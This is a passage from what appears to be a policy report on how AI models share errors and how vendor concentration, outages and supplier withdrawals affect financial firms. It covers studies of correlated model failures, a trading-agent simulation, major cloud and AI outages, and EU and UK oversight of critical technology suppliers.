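All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems with open answers, or 5.2%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models that Chen tested failed the same five. But among 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, there was no question that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed the same ten, or 12.7%. These rates are rough because the numbers of shared failures are small. The plausible range for the mathematics problems is 3% to 8%.

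Guessing explains much of the difference. With four options, the chance that 52 models all guess wrong is below one in a million, so a multiple-choice test will hardly ever include a question that every model gets wrong. Most work that deployers give to AI, such as summarising a file or extracting an income figure, has no list of options. Leaderboards therefore probably understate how often all the models in a market would get the same case wrong.

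Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models predicts such total failures poorly. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate. Pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the expected harm if harm grows with the square of the number of firms affected, but they leave out part of the danger if it grows faster.

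In Chen's data, choosing models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. Among 15 models, the average correlation on a mixture of easier tests was 0.53 for pairs from the same developer and 0.46 for pairs from different developers. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. Gorbett and Shaham work at Capital One, a US bank. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models from five families a set of true and false claims. They read the models' verdicts from their text and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models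 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This follows from the formula in the 80% example. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that is 90% accurate reduces that share to 6.3%. A lender choosing a second model should therefore put higher accuracy ahead of a different model family, at least for differences of this size.

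Gorbett and colleagues also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share a mistake. Up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their text answers were false, and this check showed that at least 11% were false without using an answer key. It misses cases where models accept a false claim and reject its opposite, but a supervisor could run it on any vendor's product.

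Models also tend to make the same mistakes on specialised tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that graded the same items. Nine judges with that correlation provide as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, judges with uncorrelated errors.

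The same holds for programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated.

All these comparisons are between AI models, but a firm that adopts AI is often replacing people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If loan officers' errors are as weakly correlated as human forecasters' errors, lending decisions could lose more variety when lenders first switch from people to AI than when the number of AI vendors later falls from five to one.

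### People whom every system fails

Averages across questions do not show which people the mistakes affect. As in the earlier example of ten lenders, systems with the same error rate may fail different people, who can then go elsewhere, or they may all fail the same people.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three competing commercial systems for each of three tasks, processing images, speech and text, across eleven datasets. In every setting, all three systems were wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were unrelated, and they were also right on the same cases more often. Competition between three vendors did not prevent this. The objection about difficulty applies here too, since a mumbled recording is hard for any speech system.

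The year before, *Picking on the Same Person* had tested shared components as one possible cause. Systems trained on the same data failed the same individuals more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it. The results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to its task. Adaptation may therefore create some variety among firms that use the same model. The EU AI Act could reduce that variety by imposing a provider's duties on lenders that adapt a general-purpose model for loan screening.

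Later work with language models suggests that using different models still protects people, even though the models' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' rankings were unrelated, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because the same quarter would get every interview. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so 20% is an upper limit on the share wrongly shut out.

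On these figures, using different models removes about three quarters of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Exclusion was only somewhat higher when firms used different models from one company than when they used a random mixture, so the number of different models seems to matter more here than the number of vendors.

The employers hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mixture of models. Among the arrangements with language models, they did worst when they all shared one model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest.

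### Trading agents that all sell at once

In financial markets, AI systems can do damage by all selling at once, even if none of them makes a factual mistake. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated this in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB research bulletin published in May 2026. The views are their own, not the ECB's.

The underlying working paper, *Ex Machina*, sets out the rules. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can choose whether to sell their share back to the fund now or stay. Selling pays 1. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which hurts those who remain. If W investors sell, staying pays

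2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the economy, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody sells and only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying is better if fewer than 20 others sell, and selling is better if more do. Below θ = 0.5, everybody should sell. Above about 0.77, everybody should stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others will do, so a panic can be self-fulfilling.

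The researchers tested two kinds of AI in the 30 places. Q-learning agents use a simple form of reinforcement learning, similar to methods already common in algorithmic trading. Each started with no knowledge, kept one running score for selling and another for staying, and adjusted its scores after each of 500,000 rounds. The language-model agents were 30 separate requests to one model, DeepSeek's R1, each with the same written description of the game.

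| Situation | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | Act together, and switch from selling to staying at about 0.56 | Act together at high and low θ, but split in the middle range |
| θ is the chance that the fund pays out at all | Nearly all sell, even when staying pays more on average | Behave much as before |
| Each sees a slightly different estimate of θ | Sell too often if the estimates are imprecise | Switch close to the point that theory predicts |

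The second row contains the most dangerous result. If nobody sells at θ = 0.8, staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6, while selling always pays 1. But each zero cuts a Q-learning agent's score for staying by a tenth, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 from selling. The agent then sells and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom gets the chance to correct its mistake. Eventually all 30 agents sell, which leaves them all worse off.

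The language-model agents calculated the average payoff and did not panic, but they were unpredictable in the middle range. There, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some sold while others stayed. Giving each copy its own estimate of θ solved the problem, because they all then predicted that the others would sell if their estimates fell below a certain level.

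These results weaken the assumption that a shared model always produces shared behaviour. Thirty separate learners herded because they had the same method and experience, while 30 users of one language model did not. The simulation can't show whether several vendors' models would have behaved differently, since Anand and colleagues used only one. It is also a simple game, with three runs for the language model. A real trading firm would give its agents its own data and instructions.

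### What a second vendor protects against

The experiments separate two risks that the phrase "vendor failure" covers. Outage risk is the chance that a model does not answer, whether because of a technical fault, the vendor's bankruptcy or the vendor's decision to withdraw the model. Error risk is the chance that the model answers wrongly.

A second vendor greatly reduces outage risk. If each of two vendors is unavailable 0.2% of the time and the causes are unrelated, both are unavailable at the same time 0.0004% of the time, which is 500 times less. The backup can sit idle until the lender needs it. The gain is smaller if both vendors use the same cloud.

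Protection against error risk is weaker and costs more. An idle backup catches no mistakes, so the lender has to run both models on every file and have a person examine those where they disagree. Suppose each file needs a yes-or-no decision and the two models are those in the right-hand column of the 80% example. They disagree on 20 files in 100, and an employee who decides those correctly cuts the lender's mistakes from 20 to 10. Models with unrelated errors would have cut them to 4, though with 32 files to examine. A second vendor protects fully against mistakes that only one vendor makes, such as those from a faulty update. Models from different firms can also share weaknesses to hostile inputs, so a second vendor protects only partly against a deliberate attack.

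Vendor concentration adds less harm when different developers' models already make some of the same mistakes. In the earlier model, where harm grows with the square of the number of firms affected, moving 100 firms from five unrelated vendors to one made expected harm from rare failures five times as large. That is a reasonable estimate for outages if the five vendors are separate. For wrong answers, expected harm would be only about 2.5 times as large with the correlation of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between different developers' models, and about 1.8 times as large with Chen's 0.46. The increase for loan files could be higher or lower, because both correlations come from test questions on which mistakes are common.

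Supervisors could replace these rough figures with better ones by testing vendors' products on the same files. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues for measuring how models behave because a count of providers may overstate how different the models are. Such tests might show that five vendors' products make only two distinct sets of mistakes. A rule that removed a vendor whose product made the same mistakes as a remaining vendor's would then only slightly reduce the market's protection against wrong answers.

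## Outages and incident records

Evidence on how often real customers lose a service together comes from the incident records that vendors, supervisors and insurers compile, because experiments can measure only how often two models give the same wrong answer. The most systematic records are from EU finance, where DORA has required firms to report major technology incidents since January 2025.

### What EU financial firms reported in 2025

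The first yearly summary is the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. It records 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law.

An incident is major if it does serious harm to the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. EU rules set thresholds for financial losses and for the effect on clients, data, services and other countries. Most incidents qualified because of how long they kept a service down or how many clients, business partners and transactions they affected. A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it.

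| Major incidents in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Affected more than one country | 31% |
| Affected more than ten countries | About 8% |
| Began with a failure at a third party | 29% |
| Related to cybersecurity | 10% |
| Affected no clients or fewer than 1,000 | Almost 60% |
| Affected more than a million transactions | 1% (30 incidents) |

The supervisors conclude that two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions, but the share in their detailed figures is slightly less than 60% for each. They think quick detection and containment may explain the limited damage.

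The 29% is a share of reports, and each firm files its own, so one failure at a supplier to fifty small banks can add fifty reports. The supervisors call this a multiplier effect. Suppose each third-party failure led to ten reports on average. The 981 or so third-party reports would then come from about 98 failures. If every other report had its own separate cause, third parties would account for only 4% of the failures but 29% of the reports. The ten is made up, but the supervisors could find the actual average by counting the separate events behind the reports. If the number of firms per event rose from year to year, that would be direct evidence that customers increasingly fail together.

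There is nothing yet to compare the 2025 figures with, because the supervisors give no count from before DORA. Banks and payment firms have reported similar incidents since 2018 under an EU payments law. The supervisors also publish the data without vendors' names, and their "third parties" include other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as technology companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether customers of the largest vendors fail together more often than customers of small ones. The supervisors plan to combine the incident reports with DORA's register of technology contracts, which should let at least them make that comparison.

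The data on harm are less reliable. Nearly 40% of reports list a cost of zero, another 10% list one below €1,000, and 15% leave the field blank. The supervisors suspect that some firms did not count their own staff's time. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered. The summary also leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025, because their final reports had not arrived by early February 2026. Long and complicated incidents are probably overrepresented among these.

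Wrong answers are unlikely to appear in incident records. Firms classify incidents under five root causes (malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event), none of which is specific to AI. If a lender's software misreads a payslip, the lender may never learn that it has had an incident.

Two of the peaks in the monthly figures came from failures in shared systems that no technology vendor sold. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in the payment system that the euro area's central banks run for other banks. Large payments stopped for about ten hours, and some salaries and pensions arrived late. On 28 April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. The big banks' data centres ran on generators throughout, but many branches, card terminals and phone networks stopped working, so customers could not reach banking systems that were running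 normally.

### Four common-cause failures

Vendors' own accounts are more detailed than the EU statistics. The four failures below are famous because they were large, so they can show how a shared fault spreads but not how often such faults occur.

CrowdStrike is a US company whose security software watches computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers a faulty update that made their Windows computers crash, and crash again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Apple and Linux computers kept working, so a firm that used several operating systems was better protected than one whose spare computers ran Windows and had received the same update.

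Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, runs a database called DynamoDB on which many of its other services depend. Programs find the database by looking up its address in the internet's directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of an automatic tool keep these addresses up to date, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. On 19 October 2025, a conflict between two of these copies caused an outage. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy was deleting old lists at the time and deleted that one too. This left the database's main address in Northern Virginia blank, and the tool could not repair it.

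The failure spread to services that relied on the database. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among those affected. Customers who kept a second copy of their data in another AWS region could still use it. But some customers in every region lost access to Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half because it checked their logins in Northern Virginia. They had no obvious way to know they depended on that region.

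The OpenAI outage of 10 June 2025 is closer to the case of the lender. OpenAI traced it to a routine operating system update on its servers, which cut many of the specialised chips that run its models off from the network. The outage disrupted both ChatGPT and the API that software companies use, though some requests still got through. A software company with a second developer's model ready could have switched to it if that developer had enough spare capacity, which is uncertain. When ChatGPT went down in June 2024, two other AI services, Claude and Perplexity, had problems on the same day, and the technology news site TechCrunch suggested that displaced ChatGPT users might have overloaded them. That was a guess, but spare capacity is a real limit if one provider serves most of the market.

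The best-documented outage since then hit Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, the meeting software Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in the servers that pass requests on to its email service. An update introduced the defect in July, but it had no effect for more than three months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that testing missed it because the tests ran mainly on weaker machines, where the problem was milder. On 12 November 2026, some servers were out of use for maintenance, Teams traffic had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft's servers can normally handle all three at once.

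The backup system then made the outage worse. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to another working server, which had the same defect and soon stopped too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were down. Engineers normally recover by undoing the latest change, but the faulty change was months old, so they had to write a new fix. The outage affected Copilot even though the defect was in the servers that pass on requests, so an AI tool can fail for all its users at once even if nothing is wrong with its model.

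### Whether a safety rule had narrowed the choice

All four failures support the correlation link, because customers of one vendor lost a service together. None gives much support to the concentration link.

Security rules in many industries require firms to protect their computers. These rules probably increased demand for software like CrowdStrike's, but they rarely name a product. After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission prevented the company from shutting outside security software out of the core of Windows. The agreement protected competition between security vendors, but it also preserved the deep access that allowed one vendor's mistake to crash the whole machine.

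AWS and Microsoft became dominant in cloud services and office software before any AI safety law existed. Slow federal approvals limited US government agencies' choice of cloud services, but most of the customers that AWS disrupted were private companies. OpenAI's outage came almost two months before the EU AI Act's first duties on model developers took effect. Public authorities set up only one of the shared suppliers in these cases, the payment system that failed in February 2025. They did so to move money reliably between banks, not to make a technology safer.

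### What the outages cost

The table shows the scale of the four failures. The 3,500 organisations in the AWS row are those whose users reported problems to a tracking site run by the network company Ookla, as quoted in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. The times of the Microsoft outage come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Most of the loss estimates come from Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, and CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers.

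| Failure | Number affected | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows devices | 78 minutes until withdrawal, then days of repairs | $5.4 billion in direct losses at the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | No count of businesses | More than ten hours | No comparable estimate |
| AWS, October 2025 | 3,500 organisations with user reports | About 14.5 hours | $38 million to $581 million insured (CyberCube) |
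| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Customers in 74 countries | Almost 24 hours | $100 million to $700 million insured (several firms) |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Insured losses cover only what insurers expect to pay, which may be a small part of what customers lose.

Estimates for the same outage also vary widely. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports that CyberCube thought the insured loss was most likely below $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million, and the insurance broker Acrisure expected $700 million.

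CyberCube's estimate depends on several assumptions. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only if an attacker caused the outage, and this one was an accident. Policies that cover accidents at an outside provider usually start paying after eight to twelve hours. CyberCube estimated that the severe disruption lasted about 18 hours, so those policies could pay out. It expected few large claims because customers had other ways to communicate, no data had been damaged or leaked, and most businesses can complete a sale without email.

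Waiting periods make insured losses grow faster than the length of an outage. If a policy pays only for the hours after the first twelve, a 14.5-hour outage leaves 2.5 insured hours and an 18-hour outage leaves 6. The second outage is about a quarter longer but has more than twice as many insured hours, so an insurer's loss estimate for a short outage is a poor guide to the losses from a long one.

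The assumption about email matters most for AI. A lender that loses email can telephone its applicants, but a lender that loses its screening tool may have to stop approving loans. CrowdStrike's update caused far greater losses than the number of affected devices would suggest, because it stopped computers that airlines, hospitals, banks and shops needed to serve people. These cases suggest that harm depends at least as much on what each firm can no longer do as on the number of firms affected, which determined harm in the earlier models of joint failure.

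### Seven outages in six days

Microsoft's outage was the first of a series in November 2026, and many people assumed the failures had a common cause. The explanations in the table come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), except Microsoft's, which comes from the company's own report.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
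|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in an update from July |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control | Malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Outage of its own system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue |
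| 17 November | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance |

The fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought a connection unlikely, but said the weaknesses they revealed might be connected.

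Independent failures sometimes cluster. If newsworthy outages happen independently at an average of one a week, about 63% of years will have at least one calendar week with four or more. A week with seven would occur less than once in two hundred years. But at an average of three a week, about 83% of years will have at least one week with seven or more. Whether November was unusual therefore depends on how many outages of this size normally happen, and nobody keeps a full count. News coverage also makes the comparison harder. In an ordinary week, few newspapers would report that customers could not sign in to a hotel website, but after Microsoft's failure editors were looking for such stories.

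One of the seven may have had a cause that other organisations shared. In October, after AI had helped to find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, the authorities urged everyone to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some systems at the National Security Agency did "not come back up". Many organisations had to install the same patches in the same few weeks, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this caused some limited outages elsewhere. An urgent warning can thus lead organisations with different vendors to take the same risk at the same time. The PHP warning cannot explain Microsoft's outage, because Microsoft had installed its defective update three months earlier. The other explanations are too brief to check.

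On the evidence so far, the November outages were separate failures that happened close together. More vendors would not have prevented the cluster, because these organisations already ran separate systems. But more vendors might have reduced the damage from Microsoft's outage, a single failure that affected customers in 74 countries.

### When a vendor or a government cuts off access

A service can also stop for every customer because somebody decides to stop it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT that day. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Software companies that used the older models through the API kept their access, so the removal affected people and firms that used ChatGPT directly.

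In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had received less than five days' notice. The cut interrupted the work of thousands of programmers, though they could still use Claude by paying Anthropic themselves.

Vendors can also change their terms for a whole group of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic, citing national security, barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. No safety law required the change, but it left those companies with one fewer major supplier, which is the effect critics expect from a safety law.

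Italy provides the clearest case of a public rule removing a supplier. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's answers about its use of personal data insufficient. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek was a newcomer, so the case fits the idea that regulation concentrates supply, though a regulator would presumably have asked an established company the same questions. Firms that had downloaded DeepSeek's open-weight models could keep running them on their own machines, since no data went to DeepSeek.

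In the United States, by contrast, the government cut off a supplier because of the company's own safety limits, not because of a safety rule. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for those that depended on them most. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in March while the case continued.

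An outage ends when engineers repair the fault, but after a withdrawal the customer has to find a replacement. Judging by the installation times in the Cambridge survey, most financial firms would have had just enough time to install one in the six months that federal agencies had, but almost none could have done so in the five days that Windsurf had.

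## How financial supervisors treat suppliers that everyone depends on

Financial supervisors faced the problem of shared suppliers before generative AI, when banks moved much of their computing to a few cloud companies. Supervisors rarely tell a bank which supplier to choose, and until recently those in the EU and the UK had little direct power over suppliers. Their experience is a useful guide to what officials can do once customers depend on a few companies.

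The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) calls the problem "ICT concentration risk", where ICT means information and communication technology. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)* (2025), a law firm's collection, reprints the act with its detailed rules. A firm runs this risk if it depends so heavily on one critical supplier, or on several related ones, that a failure could endanger its critical functions, cause it large losses or threaten the EU's financial stability. A bank can reduce its own dependence by adding a supplier, but this doesn't change how many of its competitors use its existing supplier.

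### What the cloud studies could not measure

For its 2023 report *The Financial Services Sector’s Adoption of Cloud Services*, the US Treasury interviewed financial institutions and cloud companies and found a market concentrated around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Officials couldn't determine how much of the financial system a failure at one of them would disrupt, because regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service and no reliable way to measure concentration. Each agency also collected data under its own legal powers, and none had data on the whole sector.

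The lack of a definition matters because a supervisor who only counted contracts could watch the wrong company. Suppose 80 banks store old emails with one cloud company, and 20 other banks run their payments on another. The email company has 80% of the contracts, but the payments company could do far more damage by failing. The Bank of England's figure of 79% for the three largest suppliers in the UK has the same limitation, because it counts all relationships equally.

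Indirect dependence is harder still to measure. A bank's software vendors may run on the same clouds as the bank, and the cloud companies have subcontractors too. Some institutions told the US Treasury that they only learned how many data centres they relied on when an incident happened. The UK and the EU had tried keeping registers of suppliers, but American officials thought neither had found a way to avoid recording too many or too few relationships. The American officials planned to work on common standards through the G7 and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies.

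### Safer banks in a more exposed system

Treasury officials did not regard large cloud companies as a problem in themselves. A company that serves thousands of customers can spend more on security than a small bank, and it can fix a newly discovered weakness quickly.

A cloud company generally repairs its own systems for all its customers or for none. When researchers disclosed serious weaknesses in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, in December 2021, all of a cloud company's customers were exposed until the repair and benefited from it afterwards. Banks that ran their own computers would have been exposed for different lengths of time, some of them probably much longer. Sharing a supplier can therefore shorten the average exposure and still make it more likely that everyone is exposed on the same day.

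Customers can also fail together without any fault at the supplier. Most publicly reported cloud incidents resulted from customers' own choices, such as setting access rights wrongly. After a major data theft in 2019, investigators found that one attacker had exploited about 30 similar mistakes by customers of Amazon's cloud. Small and medium-sized institutions are especially prone to such errors because they struggle to hire people who know the systems.

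A bank can protect itself in several ways. The table sets out the main ones that the US Treasury discusses, with its examples.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several data centres in one region | A fire or power cut at one site | In July 2022, Google responded to a cooling failure at one site by mistakenly routing traffic away from three zones, which made regional storage inaccessible |
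| Several regions of one provider | The failure of a whole region | In March 2021, a faulty update to Microsoft's login system caused an almost worldwide outage |
| Different providers for different applications | Losing every application at once | The application that fails has no backup |
| The same application on two providers | The failure of either provider | Cost and complexity: no institution could do this for complex uses |

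People who recommend a second supplier usually have in mind the protection in the last row. The Treasury's interviewees doubted that this protection would become practical for many complex services. The large clouds control access differently, and staff who know one cloud need training to run another. Some institutions preferred a single provider because they feared they would monitor two clouds less well than one.

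### DORA step by step

In DORA, EU lawmakers accepted that banks would keep using the same suppliers and gave supervisors powers over the suppliers themselves.

1. Every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. Supervisors collect the registers.
2. The three European Supervisory Authorities use the registers to judge which suppliers are critical.
3. They notify a supplier that they consider critical. It can respond with a reasoned statement before they decide.
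4. They appoint one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. Springlex's *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), an online copy of the relevant article, explains the choice: the job goes to the authority responsible for the customers that together hold the largest share of assets.
5. The lead overseer requests information, investigates, inspects and issues recommendations.

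In the second step, the authorities apply four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of its customers
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace

For the fourth criterion, the authorities count the suppliers in the market, look for alternatives and consider the cost of moving data and work elsewhere, according to Springlex (2024), which reprints the detailed rules. The third criterion fills one of the gaps in the American study. In the earlier example of ten loan-screening tools built on one foundation model, the authorities can count the customers of all ten as relying on the model's developer. Whether this works in practice depends on how well the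 lenders know their vendors' suppliers.

The lead overseer can't fine a supplier for declining to follow its recommendations. It can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that refuses to give information, blocks an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation. The penalty is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. A supplier that declines to follow a recommendation has 60 days to explain why, and its customers' supervisors then take over. As a last resort, these supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts.

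A threat of that kind works well against a supplier that banks can replace, but it becomes less believable as a supplier's market share grows. Carrying it out against a cloud company that hosts the core systems of hundreds of banks would cause the joint failure that DORA is supposed to prevent.

A lead overseer can recommend faster repairs to a company it oversees, but it cannot fine the company for staying slow. This weakness could matter soon, because supervisors are under pressure over how quickly large technology companies repair their products. In December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers to AI-assisted cyber attacks and for action on poor patching by big technology firms.

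### What banks still have to do

Direct oversight of suppliers doesn't relieve banks of responsibility. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of DORA's rules on suppliers, states that a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties whatever it buys from outside.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), before a financial firm signs a technology contract for a critical or important function, it must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other such functions. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. It may still choose the largest provider, because DORA does not require firms to use several vendors.

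The contract must cover nine topics for every technology service, including where the supplier processes data and how the customer gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt. It must cover six more for critical or important functions, including rights to inspect and audit the supplier, notice of any development that could affect the service, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves.

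Finally, the firm needs an exit plan for each critical or important function. The plan has to name alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back to its own machines, and the firm must test it. In October 2026, the EU's main banking regulator added guidelines for large banks on what to do if an important technology supplier has an outage or can't continue a critical service, according to *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026).

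A bank that completes these tasks can describe its own dependence quite precisely, but none of the tasks requires it to find out how many other banks have named the same alternative supplier in their exit plans.

### Nineteen suppliers and no specialist AI developer

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the announcement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says the companies' services range from core infrastructure to business and data services. The table groups the companies roughly, because several do more than one kind of work.

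| Main business | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and banking software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

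Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the suppliers under joint oversight. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but nobody set a date.

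OpenAI probably has enough customers, since 76% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models. But under DORA's criteria, the firms that use them for critical or important functions would count the most.

The replacement criterion could support or weaken the case for designating an AI developer. Connecting a program to a different model is easy, which is an argument against designating any one developer. But testing the new model is slow, and every bank would have to do it at once if a major provider failed. The authorities' decision will show whether they judge replacement by how easy it is to connect another model or by how long the whole switch takes.

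Until they decide, oversight covers AI unevenly. A bank that uses Google's models through Google Cloud buys from a company with a lead overseer, while a bank that buys similar models directly from OpenAI does not. The bank's duties are the same either way, but a cautious compliance officer might find the Google contract easier to defend. That would favour companies that operate in several layers of the AI supply chain.

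### The UK and the United States

The UK's regime for critical third parties is newer and gives regulators stronger powers. Parliament created it in 2023, but the Treasury did not name the first companies, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, until July 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned then that such suppliers "can introduce new forms of systemic risk" (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, which brought the total to nine and extended the regime beyond cloud computing (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

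| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation |
| Suppliers so far | 19 | 9 |
| First choices took effect | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who oversees them | One lead overseer for each supplier | Three regulators jointly |
| Strongest everyday power | Recommendations | Binding rules |

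The binding rules include six general principles, similar to those for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists more specific duties. Suppliers must run tests based on hypothetical disasters, assess themselves, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. Regulators can also require a review by an independent expert. Incident reports like these would have been useful in the outages of 2025 and 2026, when customers often learned the cause from a blog post days later.

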